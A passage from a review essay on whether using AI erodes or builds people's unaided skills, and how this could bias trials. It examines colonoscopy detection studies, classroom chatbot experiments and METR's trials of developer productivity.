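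An ordinary trial would report the bottom two rows. Patients examined with AI had an ADR 2.9 points higher than patients examined without it in the same months, so AI seems to help. But the ADR with AI was 3.1 points lower than the same endoscopists had achieved before they had any AI, shown in the top row. Neither difference is clearly distinguishable from zero. A simple confidence interval for the 2.9-point gain is about −1.5 to 7.5. For the comparison with the earlier baseline, Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients and endoscopists and got an odds ratio of 0.80, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.02. A value of 1 would mean no change in the odds of finding an adenoma, so the data fit anything from a substantial loss to no change, but fit a large gain poorly.

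The right comparison depends on why unaided detection fell. If the cause was something else that winter, it presumably affected aided patients as well, so the concurrent comparison is the fair one and AI added 2.9 points. If the cause was AI, the endoscopists would have stayed at 28.4% without it, so AI lowered detection in aided patients by 3.1 points. If AI caused about half of the fall, it neither helped nor harmed on balance.

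Budzyń and colleagues lean towards AI as the cause and extend the argument to earlier trials. They doubt that unaided colonoscopy in those trials "was truly the standard of care", because the endoscopists doing it may also have been using AI. If a trial's control arm had lost 6 points in this way, an apparent gain of 8.1 points would shrink to about 2. They were more cautious in their later reply to letters about the study, describing it as designed to generate hypotheses and saying only that control groups "might be indirectly influenced".

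### What else changed that winter

On 1 January 2022, a few weeks after the software arrived, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme for most of the year. The centres used the free capacity to take more diagnostic patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the software arrived to 1,382 after. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the extra work might have left doctors tired or short of time. That is possible, but the two totals overstate the increase in workload because they leave out the screening examinations that had filled some of the same slots before January.

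A change in the patients is harder to dismiss. People who had been on a waiting list may have been less likely to have an adenoma than those the centres had seen sooner. The median age fell from 62 to 59, and endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over but only 14.8% of younger ones. But the share of men rose from 38.0% to 45.4%, which should have increased detection. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, the odds ratio for unaided work after AI arrived barely changed, from 0.70 to 0.69. However, the adjustment only separated patients under 60 from those aged 60 or over, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. The records also lacked withdrawal times, which would have shown whether endoscopists were hurrying.

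Another possible explanation is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two centres with the highest results before AI had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues give each centre's results before AI and its overall total, so the results after AI can be calculated by subtraction.

| Centre | Unaided ADR before AI | Unaided ADR after AI | Change in points |
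|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% (58 of 197) | 21.0% (33 of 157) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% (43 of 198) | 20.9% (23 of 110) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% (79 of 199) | 27.6% (53 of 192) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% (46 of 201) | 19.0% (36 of 189) | −3.8 |

Regression to the mean can explain why Centre 3 fell more than Centre 2, but it doesn't easily explain the overall decline. If the centres had differed in the autumn only by chance, the low ones should have risen as the high ones fell, but they fell slightly too. Still, the result depends a good deal on Centre 3. Without it, the fall is 4.5 points, with a simple confidence interval that just includes zero. All four centres also installed the software within three weeks of one another, so anything that affected Polish endoscopy that winter affected all of them at once, and the published confidence interval doesn't account for that.

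*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that neither the number of adenomas per colonoscopy nor the number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more dangerous ones) fell significantly in the study, and finds this "difficult to square with genuine skill loss". The first objection is weak. Adenomas per colonoscopy fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of a fifth, which matches the relative fall in ADR. The count varies more from patient to patient, so the same relative fall is harder to detect. Advanced adenomas stayed level at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, but there were so few that the confidence interval includes changes of nearly half in either direction.

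Osmani also doubted whether doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months. He thought they might only have changed their habits. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a before-and-after comparison can document a decline but cannot separate lost skill from reduced effort, different patients or a general trend. In a trial, either lost skill or reduced effort would make the AI look better than it is, but effort may recover within weeks of the software's removal.

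### After the software is gone, and while it is still there

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), thirteen endoscopists at three Norwegian clinics did 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without CADe, then with it, then without it again. The order was the same for everyone and there was no randomization, so this too is a before-and-after comparison. Seven of the endoscopists were inexperienced, having done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, and six had done more. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or larger. Norway's quality register uses this measure as a proxy for the ADR because it doesn't require a laboratory report.

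| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI | Odds ratio, after v. before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% (216 of 678) | 39.5% (257 of 651) | 36.3% (173 of 476) | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| Experienced | 28.3% (304 of 1,075) | 26.7% (291 of 1,088) | 27.2% (284 of 1,045) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The inexperienced group found more polyps while they had the software, but the experienced group did not. After the software was removed, neither group differed significantly from its baseline.

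The inexperienced group's detection rate of 36.3% in the last phase is weak evidence of lasting learning, because the odds ratio was only 1.03 and the share of colonoscopies done by each endoscopist had changed. Three of the seven endoscopists, all of whom had started below the group's average, did only 14, 17 and 25 colonoscopies in that phase, so the others counted for more in the final figure. If every endoscopist had kept exactly the same detection rate as in the first phase, this change alone would have brought the group's rate to 35.8%.

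Pedersen and colleagues planned 688 colonoscopies per group in each phase, enough to detect a change of 5 points, but the inexperienced group fell well short of that number in the last phase. Patients in that phase were also older and less often had inflammatory bowel disease. Both differences make polyps more likely and could hide a small loss of skill. The inexperienced endoscopists' ordinary progress could also hide a loss, since on average about 17 months separated their first-phase and last-phase colonoscopies. Even so, the confidence intervals in both groups exclude a lasting loss as large as the odds ratio of 0.69 found in Poland, though a fall of about 5 points remains possible.

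Pedersen and colleagues propose a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish endoscopists did their unaided colonoscopies while they were still using AI for other patients, and the Norwegians did theirs after they had stopped. If working with CADe makes people search less carefully, the effect may be strongest during use and then fade. Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both studies, is therefore among those proposing an explanation in which both results are correct.

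If that explanation is right, the Norwegian result is not evidence that the earlier trials were free of contamination. In a trial that assigns AI by patient or by day, the endoscopist does an unaided colonoscopy an hour or a day after an aided one and soon returns to using the software, as in Poland. A loss that disappears in a month would still fully affect every control patient's colonoscopy.

But the Polish fall may also have had nothing to do with AI, in which case the two studies don't conflict. We can't tell from either study which account is right, because the Polish centres never removed the software and the Norwegian endoscopists did no unaided work during the AI phase. The experienced Norwegians also got no benefit from the software, and Pedersen and colleagues suspect that some of them disliked it or paid it little attention. If they never relied on it, they had no reliance to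 recover from.

A Japanese study provides a more direct check, because its endoscopists did some of their work unaided throughout a long period of AI use. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre from January 2021 to December 2023. The centre had CADe in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between rooms with and without it. The analysis covers 4,712 patients, matched so that the two groups had similar characteristics. It tracked detection with cumulative sums, running totals that show whether someone is doing better or worse than a set standard. In their unaided work, endoscopists who had started with an ADR of 25% or more improved over time, while those who had started lower showed no significant change.

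If concurrent use reliably eroded unaided detection, it should have done so here. Three years is a long time, however, and Pedersen and colleagues object that endoscopists may improve over such a period for reasons unrelated to AI. A loss from AI could sit underneath that improvement, and without endoscopists who never used the software there is no way to see it. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomes the result as reassuring but notes that developers of the CADe system were among the study's authors. (The editorial also describes the Polish decline as greatest among less experienced endoscopists. All 19 were highly experienced.)

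*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that endoscopists found significantly more large adenomas, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer, in the rooms without CADe. It attributes this to the boxes drawing attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. If so, the ADR is a poor measure of what AI does for patients, in either arm of a trial. Another explanation is that the two sets of rooms received different patients despite the matching, since endoscopists are unlikely to overlook half of all cancers. That would weaken the comparison between rooms, and perhaps the learning curves too.

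### How AI might change the way endoscopists look

Both the Polish and the Norwegian teams cite an eye-tracking experiment that suggests a possible mechanism for the loss. Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022), in *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, showed 29 short colonoscopy videos to 21 people, about half of them novices. Everyone watched each video with and without the CADe boxes, with a three-week washout in between. Viewers' eyes travelled a median of 233 centimetres with the boxes and 249 without them. In videos without polyps, where viewers had to keep searching, the boxes reduced the distance by about a tenth. Troya and colleagues presume that people were waiting for a box to appear.

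The boxes did not make viewers faster or help them find more polyps. The median viewer found 16 of the 17 polyps with or without them, and mistook normal tissue for a polyp six times with the boxes and four times without. So the experiment supports the idea that people search less widely when CADe is on. Contamination also requires that they keep searching less widely when it is off. Troya and colleagues compared reaction times between the two sessions and saw no sign that the first had affected the second, but the sessions were three weeks apart, far longer than the time between an endoscopist's patients in a trial.

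In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that endoscopists with a reliable detector may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They call this "skill reallocation". This shift could be a sensible way to work with the software and still lower detection on days when the software is off.

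For beginners, AI may instead improve later unaided performance. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six young endoscopists at one Polish centre, three who had trained with CADe and three who had trained without it. The study examined each one's first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training. Those who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, and the others in 30.3%. They also seemed to take about a minute longer over the examination, though more than a third of the times were missing. Orzeszko and colleagues think that checking frequent alerts, including false ones, taught the trainees to look carefully.

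The published confidence interval for the difference, 2.9 to 7.6 points, is much too narrow. It treats 6,000 patients as independent evidence about AI training, when the study compared only three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it. They were not randomly assigned, and their mentors differed. There are 20 ways to split six people into two groups of three, so even if every AI-trained endoscopist had outperformed all three of the others, chance alone would produce that result one time in 20. The study is best taken as a reason to expect that whether AI improves or erodes endoscopists' own skill may depend on their experience. If so, contamination could hide part of AI's benefit in a trial with trainees, whereas it would exaggerate the benefit in a trial with experts.

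### Do the earlier trials overstate the benefit?

Contaminated control arms would help to explain why CADe has performed better in randomized trials than in everyday use. A meta-analysis of non-randomized studies by Patel and colleagues found no significant difference in ADR between colonoscopies with and without the software. Orzeszko and colleagues describe a high-volume centre where detection fell after it adopted CADe. A pragmatic trial by Ladabaum and colleagues, designed to resemble ordinary practice, also found no benefit.

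If using AI lowers unaided detection, a study that compares aided patients with patients from before the software arrived has an uncontaminated control group and will find little benefit. A study that compares aided and unaided patients from the same months will find more. The Polish data show this pattern, and a few other studies fit it. The study at the high-volume centre used earlier patients as controls. *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, which was not randomized but used concurrent controls, found a gain. But these are only a handful of studies, and comparisons with earlier patients all share the weakness of the Polish one. Sorting the whole non-randomized literature by type of control group would be a better test.

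The gap also has simpler explanations. At one large American hospital, endoscopists could choose when to switch CADe on and did so in only 52.1% of cases, which dilutes any benefit. Endoscopists in a trial know that their results are being recorded and can see whether the software is running, so they may consider its suggestions more carefully than they normally would. The patients also differ, as screening programmes find many more adenomas than the mixed clinics that produced much of the evidence from everyday practice.

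However, randomized trials do not always favour AI. A trial of the EndoMind system in German private practices found no significant difference in ADR, polyp detection or withdrawal time among experienced examiners, according to ReachMD's *AI-Assisted Colorectal Lesion Detection Falls Short In Private Practice Trial* (2026). AGA's *AI assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds* reports no significant gain in adenoma detection in another recent trial, which was run at expert centres and enrolled people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer. A Taiwanese trial in high-risk patients did find more adenomas with AI, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI helps colonoscopies detect more lesions in high-risk patients* (2026).

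The null results limit how common the problem can be. If control endoscopists regularly lost 6 points while their aided work stayed the same, trials would keep showing gains of about that size even for useless software. But a null result doesn't prove that a control arm was uncontaminated. If the same doctors treated both arms and AI had made all of their work slightly worse, the trial would also show no difference.

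A reader judging any one of these trials needs to know whether its control endoscopists had used CADe before the trial and whether they used it between control patients. If they did neither, the Polish argument does not apply. If they alternated between CADe and control patients, the argument might apply, and their own ADR from the year before the trial would give a rough check, though the cautions about changing patients and caseloads still apply. Subtracting 6 from the 8.1-point average would not correct it, because the Polish figure comes from one winter in one country and the pooled trials differed in how much AI their control endoscopists had used.

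The most useful evidence on this point comes from a study that kept the two groups of endoscopists apart. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) describes a comparison of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US Veterans Health Administration, involving 269 endoscopists at 42 randomly selected facilities equipped with CADe and 547 endoscopists at 97 control facilities. Detection rose significantly with AI at every skill level. Doctors at the control facilities were not switching between aided and unaided patients as the Polish doctors were, although some may have used CADe in other jobs. A weakened control arm is therefore unlikely to explain this gain, and at least part of the benefit in the earlier trials is probably real. The result does not show how the American endoscopists who used CADe would now perform if the software failed.

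A randomized trial (ClinicalTrials.gov NCT07420309) may provide an answer for trainees. Its participants will have had no structured exposure to CADe and have at least a year of training left. The trial will compare how many adenomas the two groups miss at the end of the first year, then swap the groups and measure again.

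## Evidence from education

The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies compared endoscopists with their own earlier performance, so a change in patients or workload could look like an effect of AI. Education researchers avoid this problem by randomly assigning students to practice with or without AI, then giving everyone the same test without it. The difference in average scores is therefore a direct estimate of λ, the skilling effect, for that amount of practice.

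In a classroom, a negative λ may mean only that students who practice with AI improve more slowly than those who practice alone, not that anyone lost a skill. An endoscopist with 27 years of experience has little to gain from another dozen cases, so a negative λ among experts more probably reflects a real decline in skill or a drop in effort. Most of the education trials also randomize access to AI rather than its use, so students who ignore the AI pull the estimate towards zero.

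### A chatbot in mathematics class

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known trial of this kind at a large high school in Turkey and reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (preprint 2024, journal article 2025). About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked on practice problems, and then they took a closed-book exam in which every problem closely resembled a practice problem.

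The classes differed only in the practice period. The control classes had their books and notes, as usual. A second group also had a plain chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third had a tutor version of the same model. The tutor's hidden instructions contained the correct solution and common mistakes, and told it to give hints without revealing the answer.

| Practice with | Practice score (out of 100) | Later exam without AI (out of 100) |
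|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 (+13.7) | 26.7 (−5.4) |
| Tutor version | 64.5 (+36.1) | 31.7 (−0.4) |

In relative terms, the plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor version raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval for λ of about −9.7 to −1.1 points with the plain chatbot and −2.9 to 2.1 with the tutor version. The tutor version may therefore have done some harm, but probably less than the estimated 5.4-point loss with the plain chatbot.

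Suppose a trial had measured the benefit of the plain chatbot by comparing students who practiced with it to students who practiced without it but had recently used it. If the second group were 5.4 points worse at the practice problems too, the apparent benefit would have been 19.1 points instead of 13.7.

Accounts of the trial give different sample sizes. The abstract of the published version, *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, gives "nearly a thousand" students, which later papers often round to 1,000. The preprint lists 943 students who completed the background survey. Its main analysis excludes honors classes, which the school does not fill at random, leaving 839 students (320 without AI, 242 with the plain chatbot and 277 with the tutor version). Because Bastani and colleagues randomized whole classes, the number of classes matters more for precision than the number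 of students.

When the researchers repeatedly asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem, it was right only 51% of the time. The exam results don't suggest that students learned faulty methods from it, however. Students with the chatbot fell no further behind the others on exam problems whose practice counterparts it tended to get wrong through bad reasoning. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students were copying answers without working through them, which fits the chat records, where the most common message simply asked for the answer. A more accurate chatbot would therefore probably not have prevented the loss. The laptops did not cause the loss, since the classes with the tutor version had them too.

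Students who had used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those who had used the tutor version overestimated how well they had done on the exam. Asking participants whether AI has changed their unaided work is therefore a poor test for contamination.

### Giving up

Liu and colleagues found that chatbot users solved fewer fraction problems after losing the chatbot without warning. They also measured how often participants gave up, by letting them skip any problem. Wrong answers carried no penalty and pay did not depend on the score, so a skipped problem meant the participant had chosen not to try. A third experiment repeated the design with reading comprehension.

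| Experiment | Solved, former AI users v. controls | Skipped, former AI users v. controls |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% v. 74% | 20% v. 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% v. 77% | 10% v. 7% |
| Reading | 76% v. 89% | 8% v. 1% |

In each experiment, extra skipping can account for about half of the gap in solved problems. The rest comes from wrong answers, which may reflect less skill or less care. The evidence on skipping is weaker than that on accuracy, because uneven screening affected the first experiment and the difference in skipping in the second could easily be due to chance.

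In the first experiment, the chatbot sat in a sidebar that vanished before the final problems, while controls had no sidebar at all. The change of screen might have thrown the AI users off. So in the second experiment Liu and colleagues gave controls a sidebar too, containing worked solutions to three problems they had already seen, and removed it at the same moment. The gap in accuracy remained, so the change of screen alone does not explain it. AI users may still have been annoyed because, unlike controls, they lost something useful, but that annoyance would count as part of λ.

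Missed practice is another possible cause. Controls in the second experiment had worked through eleven problems on their own before the test, while many participants with AI assistance had asked for the answers.

### When the gain outlasts the AI

Two experiments with adults found that part of the benefit remained. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) asked 1,174 Argentine adults to answer an email from a fictional boss by diagnosing a problem in a business report. About half, chosen at random, had a chatbot. The researchers measured the chatbot's effect in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a person from the 50th percentile to the 58th.

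The chatbot raised scores by 1.24 SD among participants with less education and by 0.83 SD among those with more. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without AI. Among less-educated participants, those who had used the chatbot scored 0.17 SD higher than controls. Among more-educated participants, the difference was 0.07 SD, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This surviving gain came entirely from one question, which asked participants to explain the cause of the problem again. They could answer it by remembering what the chatbot had told them a few minutes earlier. Cruces and colleagues therefore say the gains "carry over" and avoid the word "learning". A radiologist who remembers the software's diagnosis of scan 3 won't necessarily read scan 4 any better. Such memory would matter more in a trial where people handle the same case twice, first with AI and then without.

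Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, came closer to testing learning. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. They randomly allowed AI in some computer labs and forbade it in others. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher (0.28 SD). A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 SD), although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.068).

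The first figure is probably a little too high. Students from the AI labs broke the rules more often during the immediate test, for instance by consulting outside resources, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for about a fifth of the gain. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, so the smaller figure is not inflated in this way.

### Fourteen randomized studies

Contractor and Reyes also compared their result with 14 randomized studies from 2023 to 2026 that tested students without AI and had a control group that had practiced without it. The average effect was a gain of 0.19 SD (confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). Individual estimates ranged from −0.19 SD, for the plain chatbot in Turkey, to +0.86 SD, for engineering students who had followed a structured set of prompts. The Turkish result is therefore not typical of this group.

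The average may still be too favorable. The three studies with the largest gains each had fewer than 200 participants, and small studies with unremarkable results often go unpublished. The four studies with more than 500 students produced estimates between −0.19 and +0.26. Some of the trials also built AI into teacher-led lessons, which is quite different from giving someone a chatbot. Because Contractor and Reyes included only students, the average leaves out the fractions, reading, and Argentine experiments.

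### What predicts the direction

Researchers most often predict the sign of λ from whether people get answers or explanations, but much of the evidence for this is weak. In the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, students who had AI write for them produced much better essays than controls at the time, and slightly worse ones a week later without AI. But only 9% of the AI users worked this way, or about six students. Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024), in *AI Meets the Classroom*, found no overall effect on learning in two laboratory experiments, and concluded that the effect depends on whether students substitute AI for their own learning activities. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a logic-puzzle experiment, people made more AI requests when requests were cheaper, and those who made requests did worse once the AI was gone.

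In all three, people chose how to use the AI, and those who ask for answers may differ from those who do not. In the second fractions experiment, participants who said they had never used the chatbot solved 89% of the final problems, while controls solved 77%, even though all groups had done about equally well on an easy pretest. The chatbot cannot have taught people who did not use it, so the pretest probably missed some difference in skill or motivation between the groups.

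Experiments that randomize how people use AI are better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six that steered some students towards using the same AI as a tutor, and steering raised later test scores in four of them. Five experiments in their comparison tested both a freer and a more limited form of AI against no AI at all:

| Subject | Free use | Guided or limited use | What the guidance or limit was |
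|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Turkey | −0.19 SD | −0.01 SD | Hints in place of answers, and correct solutions for the model |
| Construction engineering | +0.09 SD | +0.86 SD | A structured set of prompts |
| Java programming, Munich | −0.01 SD | −0.07 SD | A tutor that gave step-by-step support |
| Esperanto, Nottingham | +0.04 SD | −0.12 SD | Written advice on using AI to learn |
| Microeconomics, Berlin | +0.34 SD | +0.13 SD | No AI for the first ten minutes |

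Only the first two showed a clearly better result with guidance or limits. In Nottingham, the advice led students to paste questions into the chatbot less but didn't raise their exam scores. So a designer can't assume that λ will be zero or positive just because the tool gives hints.

How much work people still do themselves may be a better guide. In the Argentine experiment, Cruces and colleagues divided chatbot users by how much of the task they had asked it to help with and how long they had spent on it. Among those who asked for a lot of help, the slower half scored about 0.67 SD higher in the follow-up than the faster half, although the two halves' aided answers had been equally good. The slower participants may just have been more conscientious. Still, time on task is easy to record, and a sharp fall in it during aided work suggests that λ may be negative.

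**Length of exposure.** The most worrying results come from studies of long-term use, none of which randomized AI use. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months as they took up AI at different times. After adoption, homework scores rose by 18% and homework time fell by 30%, but scores on monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores on the high-stakes entrance exams fell by 18% and 24%, and the full loss took about two years to appear. The loss was concentrated among the roughly 80% of users who seemed to be handing their homework to the AI. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users had only small losses.

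Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used records from ALEKS, an American online mathematics platform, to compare word problems with graph problems, which are harder to paste into a chatbot. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent studying word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. On supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would lower a score of 60% to about 53%. The confidence interval for the fall in the odds runs from 2% to 44%. The platform did not record who used AI.

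Students who adopt AI may already be losing interest in school, so these studies are inconclusive. Still, a long trial could plausibly find a loss where a short one finds a gain. Students in the essay experiment had 35 minutes and nothing else to do, so those with AI spent the time they saved on reading and searching. At home, students can stop early instead. A workplace trial can likewise either fix the hours or let people leave when their tasks are done.

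A test given minutes after people lose access to the AI also reflects irritation, reduced effort and short-term memory, while a test a week later mostly measures what they have retained. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study with repeated sessions in which accuracy before each session's AI use did not detectably improve over the weeks, while accuracy on new items straight after AI use declined. The paper also cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues that found neither a loss of skill nor any learning after AI use.

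The most relevant test results depend on the delay between aided and unaided tasks in the designer's own trial. In task-level randomization, the next unaided task may be minutes away, so the immediate tests are the better guide. In a crossover trial with a month-long washout, the results after a week are more relevant, though even they may overstate how much of the effect remains.

The content of a test can favor one group over the other. The Turkish exam problems closely matched the practice problems, which gave an advantage to students who had solved the practice problems themselves. A test of material people learn from the AI's output could favor AI users instead. In the essay experiment, for example, students with AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, and the test asked about facts. Their unaided essays a week later were also somewhat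 better, so the benefit may not have been limited to facts.

In a study of 69 children learning to program in Python, those who had practiced with AI did about as well as the others on an immediate test (−0.05 SD) and perhaps better on a test a week later (+0.41 SD). The later test measured a different skill, modifying existing code, so it is hard to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the change in skill.

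### From students to professionals

A trial designer should not assume that λ has the same size in professionals as in students, and often should not assume it has the same sign. Students do worse partly because they missed practice, and a professional who already has the skill needs that practice less. Participants in the fractions experiment earned the same whether or not they tried, whereas a doctor has strong reasons to keep searching when the software is off. Effects in SD do not transfer either, because the size of an SD depends on how much the participants in a study differ from one another. Among radiologists of similar ability, a gain of 0.19 SD would be a smaller change in accuracy.

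Contractor and Reyes mention a few studies of workers, which had mixed results. An AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. The colonoscopy studies would suggest the opposite effect of experience. Programmers who learned an unfamiliar library with AI scored worse on an unaided test.

The student results are more useful for checking how much contamination it would take to change a trial's conclusion. A 25-minute AI workshop raised medical trainees' unaided accuracy by about 3 points, and the second fractions experiment lowered accuracy by 6. In a task-level trial with AI on half the tasks, the first effect would lower the measured benefit by 1.5 points and the second would raise it by 3. A measured benefit of 10 points would still be a benefit after correcting for either effect, but a measured benefit of 2 points might really be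 a harm of 1 point, before allowing for habituation.

Designers can also adapt the experiment as a pilot. They would randomly assign some professionals to do a set of cases with the AI and others to do the same cases alone, then test everyone on new cases without it. The delay before the test should match the one in the main trial. When the AI group loses the AI, the controls should lose some harmless feature of the screen, as in the second fractions experiment. A pretest on cases of realistic difficulty would help distinguish a loss of skill from missed learning, and recording time spent and cases skipped would show whether people had stopped trying.

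## Evidence from software development

Trials with programmers move from practice exercises to daily work, and they show that it is hard to keep an unaided arm once people are used to AI. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) did not yet face this problem in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, in which they asked developers to write a web server as quickly as possible. Those with GitHub Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, finished 55.8% faster than a separate group without it. Each person did one task, so nobody switched from aided to unaided work during the experiment. But writing one small program from scratch is unlike most software development, in which people change large bodies of existing code.

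### METR's trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used real work. It was run for METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do. The participants were 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who had worked on their project for an average of five years. Each developer listed bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and the Claude models of early 2025.

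The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%. The result is dated, since developers have replaced those tools, and it comes from people who knew their projects unusually well. But the trial used the task-level randomization described in earlier sections, with AI allowed on about half the tasks, so earlier AI use could have affected both arms.

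A developer could learn something on an aided task and use it on an unaided one. One participant asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, and so discovered a testing function in its code. Another used Cursor to learn how to write a type of test they hadn't written before. If they later did similar work without AI, they would be faster than before, and the AI would look less useful. But a developer who lets the AI write part of a program may know that part less well and be slower when an unaided task leads back to it, which would make the AI look more useful.

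Developers' unaided skills could also decline as they use AI more. Becker and colleagues raise this possibility when discussing the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience, who was about 25% faster with AI. They note that a speed-up like this could mostly reflect slower unaided work. The speed-up itself is doubtful, because a second developer later reported having had over 100 hours of experience, and including that developer's tasks brings the estimate to about zero. Some decline in skills could also predate the trial, since 93% of the participants had already used AI chatbots or similar tools. Random assignment cannot remove that effect, because the same people did tasks with and without AI.

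The third possibility is that developers got better at using the tool, which would affect the aided arm. Only 44% had used Cursor before. When Becker and colleagues left out up to the first eight aided tasks each developer completed, the slowdown stayed about the same. They also compared tasks by the developer's hours of Cursor experience and found no clear change over the first 50 hours. Both checks had little statistical power, and neither isolates unaided work, so the slowdown would have looked steady if aided and unaided work had both sped up by the same proportion. Becker and colleagues examine 21 possible explanations for the slowdown but mention a change in unaided skill only in their remark about atrophy.

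Contamination may have changed the size of the slowdown, but a rough calculation suggests that it was not the cause. If AI made no difference to aided work, and the whole gap arose because developers had learned from the AI and become faster without it, their unaided tasks would have taken 16% less time than if they had never had AI. Since they had AI on only about half of their earlier tasks, the straight-line assumption implies that constant AI use would make unaided work about 30% faster. People with five years on the same project are unlikely to have learned that much in a few months. If their unaided skills had instead become rusty, that would have slowed the unaided arm and hidden part of the slowdown.

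This calculation assumes that aided and unaided tasks came after similar amounts of AI use. The coin toss did not guarantee that, because developers received their assignments in batches and chose the order themselves. Someone who did the unaided tasks first would have done them after less AI use, and perhaps with more energy. No developer reported choosing the order this way, but Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

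Direct use of AI in the unaided arm was rare. Becker and colleagues checked 54 screen recordings of unaided tasks and found it in 3, at least one of which seemed accidental. In the aided arm, developers used no AI beyond autocomplete in 16.4% of the recordings. Both kinds of noncompliance would normally pull the estimate towards zero, so neither explains the slowdown either.

### The second trial

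METR started another trial in August 2025, when more developers were using agents such as Claude Code, which can carry out a whole programming task with little supervision. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten had taken part in the first trial. The other 47 came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones.

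| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later intervals include zero. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but it bases this on conversations with participants and calls the trial data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

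The main reason is that more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half their tasks without AI. Although METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse, it puts more weight on developers' higher expectations of AI. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, conducted between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29% of salary to keep AI tools for a month (METR, 2026). The question was hypothetical and METR considers the answers weak evidence, but they suggest why it is hard to recruit people for a trial that withholds AI on half their tasks.

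Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part said that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The share of tasks withheld is unknown. One developer avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Some developers also left tasks unfinished after being randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks assigned this way.

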